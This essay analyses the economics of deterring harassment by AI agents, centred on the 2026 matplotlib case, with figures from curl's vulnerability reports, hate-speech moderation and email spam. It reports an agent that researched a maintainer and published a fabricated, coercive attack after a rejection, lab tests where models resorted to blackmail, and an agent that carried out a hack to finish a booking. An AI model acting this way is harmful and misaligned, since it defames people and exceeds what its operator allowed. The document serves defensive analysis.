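# Making harassment by AI agents costly enough to stop

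## What harassment by an AI agent looks like, and when a cost would stop it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions such as browsing the web, writing and posting. Harassment by an AI agent is abuse of a person in which the agent gathers the material, writes the text and delivers it with little or no human approval of each step. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and pays for it, and the target is the person it attacks. People have long used automated accounts to harass others. With a language model, such an account can also read about the target first and write something that fits that person, for very little money.

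The low cost of harassment by AI agents is a large part of the problem, so some remedies are meant to raise that cost. A website can charge a fee, hold a deposit, limit how much one account may post or make the sender's computer solve a puzzle, and a court can penalise the operator afterwards. Whether any of these would work depends on the kind of attack and what the attacker wants from it.

### The matplotlib case

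The best-documented case, from February 2026, involves Matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python that is maintained by volunteers and downloaded about 130 million times a month. Like many open-source projects, it had begun to receive a stream of poor code from people using AI tools. Its maintainers had responded with a human-in-the-loop policy, which requires any new code to have a person behind it who can show that they understand the change.

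An account called MJ Rathbun then submitted a small performance improvement through GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the submission was clearly machine-made and noticed that the account's profile carried the crustacean emoji typical of OpenClaw. OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer, had come out about two weeks earlier. The submission answered an issue labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks that the project sets aside for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had written up the issue, had spent longer describing and benchmarking the improvement than it would have taken to code it, so that a newcomer could get some practice. Shambaugh closed the submission, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* calls the closure routine.

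In response, the agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions to matplotlib and searched the wider web for personal information. On 11 February it published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, with Shambaugh's name in the title. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy, blamed the rejection on insecurity and, by Shambaugh's account, presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, which Willison quotes as saying "Judge the code, not the coder." A second post listed lessons from the affair, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later published an apology, but the first post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

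Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public reply. In a follow-up, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post and readers had not seen his reply or the GitHub discussion.

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the case containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Benj Edwards, one of its two reporters, later explained that he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had used a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog in place of the blog's actual words (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor-in-chief published a note admitting a serious failure and apologised to Shambaugh. Nobody at Ars Technica wished Shambaugh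 harm, but he still had a second set of false statements to get corrected, this time in an established news outlet.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement, which Shambaugh quoted at length, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had installed OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything the agent did. They told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog often about its work, and to set itself scheduled reminders for nearly all of this. They supervised it with replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

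By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it was published. When the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". The Decoder reported that the operator also apologised. Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted and noted that the statement did not explain why the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

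OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, and this agent's operator published its file. The file described the agent as a programming "God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to let humans or other AI systems intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file surprisingly tame. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safety training, but this file was only a character sketch in plain English.

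### How much the agent did alone

Most of what is known about the operator's role comes from that anonymous statement. Before it appeared, 404 Media wrote that it was impossible to know whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting by itself or a human pretending to be one. Suspecting a human was reasonable at the time. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had just opened, and *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, puts its early registrations at 2.6 million. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there.

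Shambaugh puts 75% on the agent having written and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% on the operator having ordered or approved it, and 5% on a person having written it or prompted it by hand in a chat window. The main evidence for autonomy is the account's activity record. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours in. The research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The posts are in the style of a language model, while the operator's own statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which makes trolling less likely.

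However, nobody can verify who the operator is, and the operator had good reason to play down their own role. The activity record is strong evidence that a program was doing the work, but it cannot rule out that somebody sent the agent an instruction at some point during those 59 hours, such as in the seventh hour. Shambaugh has no logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, and better ones may never turn up because, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server.

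The 75% also leaves open where the agent's combative character came from. OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md, and the operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file. The operator may have written a combative character and then neglected it, or the character may have drifted as the agent rewrote the file.

Shambaugh thinks it matters little which of these accounts is correct, since on any of them personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That seems right for the target, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to deter the next attack by raising its cost. An operator who orders an attack can weigh that cost against what they want from it, while one who isn't monitoring the agent never makes the comparison.

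No one knows how often such attacks happen. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists six reports of the matplotlib case under *Incident 1373*, and four of them are Shambaugh's own posts. Nine months later, in November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and the example Matias linked to was Shambaugh's. Related incidents include one recorded in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), in which an agent made a fake dating profile with a real person's photographs, without permission.

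Few cases are on record, but that is poor evidence that attacks are rare. A case is recorded only if the target recognises that an agent is responsible and is willing to draw more attention to the accusations. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw worked. The Casualty Actuarial Society, whose magazine followed up the story in mid-2026, observed that he had come forward at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

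### Four forms of attack

The matplotlib post was a single public attack, and its harm comes from remaining where an employer or a stranger might find it. Shambaugh worried less about human readers, who might ask what had happened, than about a future employer's AI system that searches his name and treats the post as true. An attacker who publishes a single post like this pays a per-message charge only once.

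In a flood, many accounts send the target more messages than they can read, block or report. In a co-written piece excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Rumman Chowdhury argued that blocking and muting work well enough against occasional abuse but do little when a group keeps sending messages from different accounts, because the target has already seen the messages by the time they block anyone. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, a reader described giving up a social media page after a stalker targeted it with 300 bots supplied with the reader's personal information. Nobody has confirmed that story. Floods are the form of harassment most like email spam, and PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* examines a similar remedy, in which software detects probable abuse and quarantines it before the target has to look at it. A charge on senders would act earlier, before the message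 exists, and the total would rise with every message.

An agent can harass someone by complaining to people with power over them, such as an employer, a licensing board or the police. The attacker needs to persuade only one official to open a file, and the target then has to answer it even if the complaint is baseless. Li, an actuary writing about insurance for AI agents, mentions the closest documented example, though it was not harassment. An OpenClaw agent reportedly escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. If that report is accurate, an institution may act on an agent's initiative much as it would on a person's. Charging the sender is most awkward for this form of harassment, because institutions keep complaint channels free so that people with real grievances and no money can use them.

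The last form is the coercive threat, meant to make the target pay, keep quiet or give way. Shambaugh sees the attack on him partly as coercion, an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It could not have worked, since the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. In laboratory tests in 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that language models sometimes resorted to blackmail without being told to. The testers had deliberately built scenarios that left the models no other way to reach their goal, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. People already use AI tools to make threats. *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic* (Hsu, 2025) describes how the activist Caitlin Roper received AI-generated images of her own violent death.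 Those threats show what people can do with the tools, but they are not evidence of an agent acting alone.

### When an attack is worth making

Each of these forms of harassment could come from any of three kinds of attacker. A profit-seeking attacker will drop a method that loses money. A grudge-holder wants a particular person to suffer and is willing to spend something to make that happen. An unattended agent's operator wanted something else entirely and may be the last to learn of the attack.

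For an attacker who does weigh gains against costs, sending a message is worthwhile when

q·v > c + p·F

Here q is the chance that the message succeeds, v is the value of success to the attacker, c is the cost of sending the message, p is the chance that the attacker is penalized for it, and F is the size of that penalty. The left side is the average gain per message and the right side is the average cost. Subtracting p·F from both sides gives the break-even cost, q·v − p·F, above which the attacker loses on average by sending the message.

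Some invented numbers show the difference. Shambaugh imagines a blackmailer who demands $10,000. If one recipient in 10,000 paid, each message would bring in a dollar on average, and with no risk of a penalty, any charge above a dollar per message would make the scheme unprofitable. If each message also carried a one in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 fine, the break-even charge would fall to 50 cents. Even a small charge matters a lot because the blackmailer has to send so many messages for each one that succeeds.

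Someone with a grudge might be willing to pay $200 to see a particular person disgraced, and might think a single public post has an even chance of doing it. That post is worth $100 to them, so the $1 charge that makes blackmail unprofitable would hardly deter them. The same charge would deter them from sending 1,000 messages that are worth $100 in total, because each message is worth only ten cents to them, a tenth of the charge. The effect of a per-message charge therefore depends on volume as well as motive, and is weakest against a single damaging post, the kind of attack Shambaugh suffered.

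Even a large F does little to solve that when p is close to zero, because p·F stays small for any fine that a court would realistically impose. The deterrent then has to come from c. Shambaugh wrote that it is in practice impossible to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on, and that joining Moltbook took only an unverified account on the social network X. A contributor to AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, likewise writes that victims have no recourse against an agent that nobody can trace. This problem is separate from whether the law holds operators responsible.

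Loss of reputation is also a penalty, but in the matplotlib case it could affect only one of the two parties that published falsehoods. Ars Technica, which had a reputation and readers to lose, retracted and apologised within days. Over 1,300 people commented on its statement, and Shambaugh cites the episode as the ordinary system working. The agent had no reputation to lose, and its operator had never attached a name to it.

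### Agents that nobody is watching

If the operator's account is true, nobody made the calculation above before the matplotlib attack. An OpenClaw agent acts when software prompts it. WBUR (2026) describes a "heartbeat" that prompts the agent every 30 minutes to take up some task, which can look spontaneous from outside. At each prompt, the language model receives text, including its instructions and stored notes, and produces the next action. The price of an action can influence what the model does only if the text includes that price or the model already associates the action with one. The operator's published SOUL.md does not mention money or penalties, and the bill for running the models went to the operator.

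A later comment by the agent is a small sign of how cost might matter. It wrote that its operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge. The agent said it received this guidance after the attack. The operator's statement mentions no such message, and Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, so this is weak evidence.

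Even an agent that has read about a charge may treat it as another obstacle to its task. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes several agents that broke rules to reach a goal, including an Australian man's assistant that carried out a hack when asked to book a place in a sold-out fitness class.

That leaves two ways for a cost to stop an unattended agent. It can block the action, as when a site requires payment to post and the agent has no money. Or it can alert the operator, through an unexpected bill or a suspended account, so that they step in. An operator who notices may still let the agent run. MJ Rathbun's operator did so despite knowing about the angry reaction, and Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. Such an operator is weighing costs after all, with curiosity as the value of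 v, so the charge has to be large enough to outweigh it.

### Two tests

A mechanism that raises the cost of an attack should be judged by whether it stops the attacker and whom else it stops. It can stop the attacker only if the attacker can't get around it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that matplotlib require a $100 fee with each code submission from an AI agent. The fee might well have kept MJ Rathbun out, either because the agent could not pay or because its operator would have noticed the charge. But it would have done nothing about the post itself, which the agent published on its own website, where matplotlib's maintainers collect no fees.

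A $100 fee on every submission would also drive away the beginners for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside. Charging only agents would spare them, but maintainers would then have to tell agents from people, and in this case observers argued for days over whether they were looking at an agent or a person.

A uniform charge works only if it is above the attacker's break-even cost and below what honest senders can and will pay. There may be room for such a charge against the blackmailer in the example, whose messages are worth a dollar each, at least where honest people send few messages and care about each one. There is hardly any room against the grudge-holder, because very few people would pay more than $100 to post a single message.

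## How much cheaper it is to attack than to answer

The charge needed to stop harassment depends partly on how little an attack costs without it. Complaints about the imbalance often confuse three ratios, each of which measures some cost to other people per dollar the attacker spends. The reply ratio covers only the cost of writing an answer. The harm ratio covers everything the target loses, including time spent answering, distress, lost work and a damaged reputation. The workload ratio covers the work created for moderators, editors, complaint officers and anyone else who has to deal with the attack. The harm and workload ratios add up to the cost asymmetry, which is the total cost to the target and others per dollar the attacker spends.

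These measures can move in different directions. A target who ignores an attack spends no time replying, so the reply ratio is zero, but they may lose more work because the accusation stands unanswered. A two-line complaint to a licensing board might take the target an afternoon to answer and the board several months to close. Economists' figure of about 100 to 1 for email spam is a different measure, since it divides the harm by what spammers gain rather than by what they spend.

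The best-known statement of the imbalance is Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated it in January 2013, according to the Wikipedia entry quoted in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The law is an aphorism, and Brandolini took no measurements to support it. The tenfold figure covers only the effort of replying, and it dates from a time when a person still had to make up the bullshit.

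### A worked example

Suppose an agent researches a person and writes a 1,000-word attack, slightly shorter than the post about Shambaugh. The finished text is roughly 1,300 tokens, a tiny part of the cost. The model reads far more than it writes because it rereads its instructions, its notes and the pages it has found at each step. Say it reads 400,000 tokens in all and writes 20,000, including drafts and reasoning. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the reading costs 80 cents and the writing 20 cents, so the attack costs $1.

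The target then spends 10 hours finding the post, gathering evidence and writing an answer. If an hour of the target's time is worth $25, the answer costs $250 and the reply ratio is 250 to 1. Every input is an assumption, including the token prices, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Input | Assumed value | Reply ratio if the input is ten times higher | Reply ratio if the input is ten times lower |
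|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written | 420,000 | 25 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |
| Price of tokens | $2 and $10 per million | 25 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |
| Target's time | 10 hours | 2,500 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| Value of that time | $25 an hour | 2,500 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

If the true values of any two of these inputs were ten times more favourable to the target, the attacker would still have an advantage of 2.5 to 1. If three were, the attacker would pay $4 for every dollar of the target's time.

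The example leaves out the operator's own time, which may well be the largest cost of a single attack. If someone spends two hours setting up an agent to attack one person, and their time is also worth $25 an hour, the attack costs $51 and the ratio drops to about 5 to 1. That isn't much better for the attacker than researching and writing the same post by hand, which would take $75 worth of time if it took three hours, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The agent's advantage comes with repetition. If the same two hours of setup produce attacks on 100 people, each attack costs $1.50 and the ratio is about 167 to 1. An unattended agent like MJ Rathbun has the same advantage from its first attack, because its operator had already set it up for another reason.

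Estimating the harm and workload ratios takes even more guesswork. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the target will lose a job worth $50,000 because of the post. That adds $500 to the average harm and brings the harm ratio to 750 to 1. If three volunteer moderators also spend an hour each on the dispute, at the same $25 an hour, the workload ratio is 75 to 1 and the cost asymmetry is 825 to 1. Well over half of that total comes from the chance of losing the job, which is also the hardest number to estimate.

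### What falling prices change

The price of tokens matters less than the cost of getting work of a given quality, since a newer model may do the same job with fewer or cheaper tokens. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. The longer report behind that estimate, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives a fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do so for 0.04 cents. The cost fell 750-fold, compared with less than 50-fold under the average trend, so the trend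 for an individual task can differ widely from the average.

If the price of the $1 attack followed the average trend, it would fall to about 8 cents after a year and just over half a cent after two. If the target still spent 10 hours, the reply ratio would rise from 250 to 1 to about 3,250 to 1 after one year and about 42,000 to 1 after two. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, written in August 2026, uses measured costs per task and gives an even steeper fall, to about a thirtieth of the original cost in a year.

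Neither estimate covers the cost of researching and defaming someone. But the price of a fixed level of ability is the right kind of measure, because the matplotlib case showed that models were already good enough to do this in February 2026. Attackers might also spend the savings on better models or more attacks. CatalystNeuro expects cheaper models to lead AI users in general to spend more on them.

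The ratio exaggerates how much the later price falls affect an attacker's decision. The blackmailer in the earlier example took in an average of $1 per message. If researching each message cost $1, the blackmailer would only break even. At 8 cents a message they would gain 92 cents, and a website would have to charge at least that much to make the scheme unprofitable again. Another 13-fold fall would multiply the ratio by 13 again but add only 7 cents to the gain. Someone who thinks one damaging post is worth $100 would have attacked at any of these prices. Cheaper models therefore matter most to people who attack in bulk, and most of the effect comes before the price gets close to zero.

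### Machine-written papers

The nearest measurements come from other fields where machines write and people have to check. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, describe a way to cheat at academic conferences. Large AI conferences tend to accept a steady share of the papers they receive, often 20 to 30%. A cheat could therefore submit a mass of weak machine-written papers, expecting reviewers to reject nearly all of them, so that the conference accepts more of the rest. If the conference accepts a share α of everything and receives N_h papers from people and N_a from machines, the chance of acceptance for a human paper rises to

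α · (1 + N_a / N_h)

With 10,000 human papers, 2,000 fake ones and a 25% acceptance rate, that chance rises from 25% to 30%.

Shan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, produced a paper for $2.33 in under 20 minutes. They put the cost of having an agent submit it at less than a dollar. They tried the whole process once and promptly withdrew the paper. Their trial showed that the process can work, but it isn't evidence that anyone is using it.

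They have much less data on the cost of reviewing. They write of thousands of hours of unpaid reviewing and millions of dollars in lost time, but did not count either. If three reviewers each spent two hours on a paper, with their time valued at $25 an hour, the workload ratio would be about 45 to 1. Sending the same paper to more conferences would raise the ratio, because the cheat would pay to write it only once.

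### The curl project

The maintainers of curl have published much better figures about the people who do the checking. curl is free software for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. By the time it ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were AI slop (worthless machine-written text) and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours apiece.

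That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, or $38 to $300 at the $25 rate used above. The eight reports that arrived in the week before the post would have taken 12 to 96 hours, and some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. With one genuine flaw in every 20 reports, the team was spending 30 to 240 hours for each flaw it confirmed. These figures are one maintainer's estimates, and nobody recorded how long the reporters took, but a reporter who pasted in a chatbot's answer may have spent a few minutes.

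Most of these people were not attacking anyone. Some wanted the reward, and Stenberg thought that many believed they were helping. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, he described the project's attempts to deter them. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned user could come back with a new account, and public shaming worked only partly.

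The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. This lowered v, the value of success in the break-even formula, whereas a fee would have raised c. Stenberg preferred ending the bounty to charging reporters a fee, even one refunded for valid reports, partly because a fee would also keep out some people with real findings. At first the change seemed to work, and Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". However, the project had moved its reports from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which Stenberg acknowledged might explain part of the drop.

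The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and received more reports than before, of much better quality. Asked what had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By May, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. For a stretch in October, about 10 new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly notes. On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Its disclosure policy still rules out any reward.

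In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the reports were typically accurate, though far too wordy, and that fabricated AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The team's workload had still grown. In slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each issue takes hours to days of work and noted that better reports take longer. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function fairly quickly, but has to investigate one that is mostly right.

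A better-researched attack is likely to take its target longer to answer. A careful reply to the post about Shambaugh had to separate what he had really done from what the agent had made up. Curl's team can't simply ignore reports written with AI, because in September one such report, from a scanner run by Anthropic, revealed one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. Licensing boards and employers can't simply ignore complaints either, since some are true.

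Stenberg's slides also quote a larger ratio from Contrast Security, a company that sells software security products. An AI scan of one of its large applications cost $315 and returned 3,560 possible problems. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. The company has an interest in making such scans look expensive, and the half hour per finding looks more like an assumption than a measurement. If the engineers were paid only $25 an hour, the ratio would still be about 140 to 1.

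### The cost of moderating hate speech

Social media companies could spare targets some of this work by finding and removing abuse themselves. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated what that would cost for hate speech on Twitter. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label a sample of 540,000. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

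They then simulated a system in which software scores every tweet and people review those with the highest scores, taking account of how much attention each tweet is getting. If reviewers were paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate speech would cost 7.9% of Twitter's global revenue for eight languages, or about 1.3% for English alone. The moderators Twitter reported having at the time would have prevented only about a quarter of the exposure, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the company could have afforded to do far more.

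The figures cover the cost of defence but not the cost of writing the hateful tweets. They also date from 2022, when people wrote most abuse themselves, and the cost of defence would rise if agents produced more of it. A reviewer can usually recognise hate speech by reading it, but can't tell from the text alone whether a named person did what a post accuses them of. Someone would have to investigate, as curl's team does with each report, and that takes much longer than reading a tweet.

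### Whether AI helps the target as much

The target can use AI too, which could lower all these ratios. An agent could collect the attacker's posts, compare the accusations with the public record, draft a reply and fill in the forms to have a page taken down. If it did all this for $1, the reply ratio in the worked example would fall from 250:1 to 1:1.

The result depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Let T be the value of the target's time that AI can't replace, d the cost of the AI that helps the target, and a the cost of the attack. The reply ratio is then (T + d) / a. If AI becomes k times cheaper for both sides, the ratio becomes

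(T + d/k) / (a/k) = (k·T + d) / a

which grows with k unless T is zero. Suppose that AI saves the target nine of the 10 hours, at a cost of $1. The remaining hour is worth $25, so the ratio falls to 26 to 1. A year later, with AI 13 times cheaper for both sides, it is 326 to 1, which is worse than before the target had any help.

The help is still worth taking, because it saves the target nine hours. The ratio has risen only because the attacker now pays even less. But cheaper AI will not close the gap by itself as long as answering takes any of the target's own time.

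Curl's experience suggests that defenders who use AI heavily still have to spend a good deal of their own time. Stenberg credits AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and says that AI reviewers catch mistakes in new code that people have missed. But the tools are much less reliable at judging how serious a problem is. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with one.

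In November Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 more reports, Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, and it accepted five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but the team usually did not accept its assessment of severity. Moderators and complaint officers mostly have to judge how serious a problem is, which is the part the scanner usually got wrong.

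Tonneau and colleagues similarly found that none of the software they tested could identify most hate speech without also flagging a lot of harmless tweets, but that about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. The scores were therefore good for choosing which tweets people should read first. The most capable model they tested, GPT-5.1, is about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the human labellers agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any software can do.

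AI may also be able to help persuade people. In a 2024 study published in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for using AI to correct false accusations, but the participants had agreed to a conversation tailored to their own reasons for believing the theory. Someone who comes across an attack while looking up a job applicant probably won't have that kind of conversation.

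Even a correction that people believe may not repair the damage. In a 2016 paper, *Belief Echoes*, the political scientist Emily Thorson showed people false negative information about political candidates and then corrected it. The false information still lowered their opinion of the candidate, even when the correction came immediately and they fully accepted it. The effect may be larger or smaller for private individuals, and an experiment can't show how an employer would act, but the result suggests that part of the harm remains after the target has disproved the claim. Some readers also never see the correction, as happened in the matplotlib case.

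### Costs that stay with people

Distress is the clearest example of a burden that AI can't take over. An agent can read the messages for the target, but the target still knows that someone is attacking them and that other people may be reading the attacks. Stenberg has written repeatedly about the mental strain on the curl team, even though its reporters mostly meant no harm. In May he mentioned that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours.

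Verification also needs people, because some facts are not online. The target may be the only person who knows what was said in a private conversation or which old document would settle the matter. An agent can draft the reply, but the target has to check every line, since any false statement would give the attacker something new to use. Ars Technica withdrew its article because of an error by a reporter who had skipped that kind of check.

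The target also has to be believed, and an AI-written answer may make that harder. curl's policy asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own voice and not to paste in long machine-written explanations, because every extra page takes up the maintainers' time. Similarly, a target who answers a machine-written complaint with a machine-written rebuttal saves several hours but shifts some of that work to the official, who now has two long documents to check.

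## What email spam showed about senders' costs

Email spam is the closest precedent for messages that cost almost nothing to send but make work for other people. Engineers, economists and governments have been trying to make it unprofitable since the 1990s. Most spammers were running a business, so researchers could measure their earnings and work out that a charge of a few dollars per million messages would have ruined them. That figure is a misleading guide to what would stop someone with a grudge, who isn't sending messages for profit.

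### How spam made money

From about 2005, three kinds of business shared the trade in spam-advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software. Merchants, organised as "affiliate programs", ran the online shops, took card payments and arranged delivery. Independent advertisers called affiliates brought in customers, by spam or other means, and typically earned 30 to 50% of each sale. Affiliates often rented a botnet to send their messages, using a network of ordinary people's computers that a criminal had infected and could control remotely.

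In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed one spam email through to the delivery of the order. On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a web address registered in Russia nine days earlier, and a machine in Brazil served the shop's pages. The checkout page came from a computer in Turkey, and the payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the order arrived from Chennai, India.

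The affiliate earned a commission only when a message led to a sale. In the break-even formula, q is therefore the chance that one message produces a sale, and v is the commission. Affiliates could look up v and knew the cost of renting a botnet, but until 2008 nobody outside the trade had a reliable figure for q.

### What 350 million messages earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, obtained one by observing part of Storm, a large botnet of the time. Storm's operators sent instructions from a few master servers, through infected machines that acted as relays, to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which served as relays. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign passed through, the researchers replaced the link in the message with one to their own copy of the shop. They sent no spam themselves, and the message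 went to the same people it would have reached anyway. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless site that recorded what they put in their basket and showed an error when they tried to check out.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, Storm's operators sent 347.6 million pharmacy messages through these relays. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The copied shop had 10,522 visits that seemed to come from real people, and 28 of those visitors tried to buy something. All but one chose a male-enhancement product. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, or slightly more than $100 a day.

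The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Kanich and colleagues report that renting delivery cost just under $80 per million messages, so an affiliate would have paid nearly $1,000 to make a sale worth about $100, and would have kept only half of that. Renting would have made sense only at a twentieth of that price. Because the spam kept coming, they inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves and paid no rent. From the roughly 1.5% of the botnet they observed, they estimated that the full campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year if it never paused.

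All of this rests on 28 people, and nobody knows whether their card payments would have gone through. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers against applying the rate to other campaigns. But they thought spammers' profit margins were thin enough to make them sensitive to new defences, and later evidence supports this. In a breakdown by Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, direct costs were 70.8% of revenue, indirect costs 12.8% and profit 16.3%. On those figures, a rise of about a fifth in costs would have eliminated the profit.

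### How much harm for each dollar earned

Spammers also earned very little compared with the harm they caused. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam caused almost $20 billion of harm a year and earned spammers and their merchants about $200 million. This is the ratio of about 100 to 1 mentioned earlier, which they call the externality ratio.

Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog, reconstructed the largest part of the estimate:

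- People send about 90 billion spam messages a day, of which 1.2% reach an inbox. That makes 1.08 billion a day, or 394 billion a year.
- Deleting each one takes 5 seconds, for a total of 547.5 million hours.
- At $25 an hour, that time is worth $13.7 billion.

Rao and Reiley add $6.5 billion for filtering, extra servers and the staff who run them, which brings the total to about $20 billion.

Several of these inputs are guesses. According to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans asked around and thought one second per message was more realistic. That would reduce the cost of lost time to about $2.8 billion and the ratio to 46 to 1. Gans and Hern, in *The economics of spam* (2012), both put spammers' revenue at around $300 million, but the figure in the original article's abstract is $200 million. With revenue of $300 million and one second per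 message, the ratio is 31 to 1. It is also unclear who bears the cost. The abstract attributes it to American firms and consumers, while a passage Hern quotes from the article describes it as worldwide.

Even a ratio of 31 to 1 is high. By Hern's account of the article, car theft costs society about $10 for every dollar the thieves make, and driving causes about 5 cents of harm and 60 cents of benefit per mile.

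The blog Stop Junk Mail had a more basic objection. The calculation works out at about 22 seconds a day for each American internet user, and the blog thought it absurd to suppose people would otherwise have spent those seconds earning money. This objection matters less for harassment, because the target in the earlier worked example lost 10 hours, enough to miss a day's work.

### What keeps spam out of inboxes

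People still send huge amounts of spam, but most of it never reaches anyone. Mail providers achieved this mainly by lowering q, the chance that a message gets through and succeeds.

A blocklist is a shared record of computers that have recently sent spam. Its operators watch email addresses that no real person uses, so anything that arrives there is almost certainly spam. Mail servers elsewhere can then refuse messages from the same computer. Kanich and colleagues downloaded one such list every half hour. The list included 81% of the Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries. Most of those were on the list before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of the others appeared within an hour and a half.

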